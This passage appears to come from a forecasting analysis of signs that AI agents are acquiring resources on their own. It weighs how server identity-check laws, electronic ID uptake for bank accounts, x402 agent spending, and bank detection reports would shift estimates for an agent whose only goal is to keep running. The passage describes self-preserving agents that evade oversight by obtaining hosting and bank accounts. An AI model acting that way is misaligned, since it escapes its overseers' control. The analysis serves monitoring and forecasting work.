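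A law requiring identity checks for small servers would change the forecast most for an agent whose only goal is to keep running, because it would affect the easiest route. It would have less effect if only one country passed it, since hosting companies elsewhere could serve the same customers. For bank accounts, the share of customers using electronic ID is more informative than the number of countries with a digital ID wallet, because if few people use the wallet, about as many as before will verify their identity by photograph.

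Some of these figures could mislead. Spending through x402 might pass $1 million a month because owners gave their agents larger budgets, so analysts would need to check who funded the wallets. Confirmed cases depend on banks looking for them. If three banks reported agents among their customers in the same month, a new detection tool might have found accounts opened long before.
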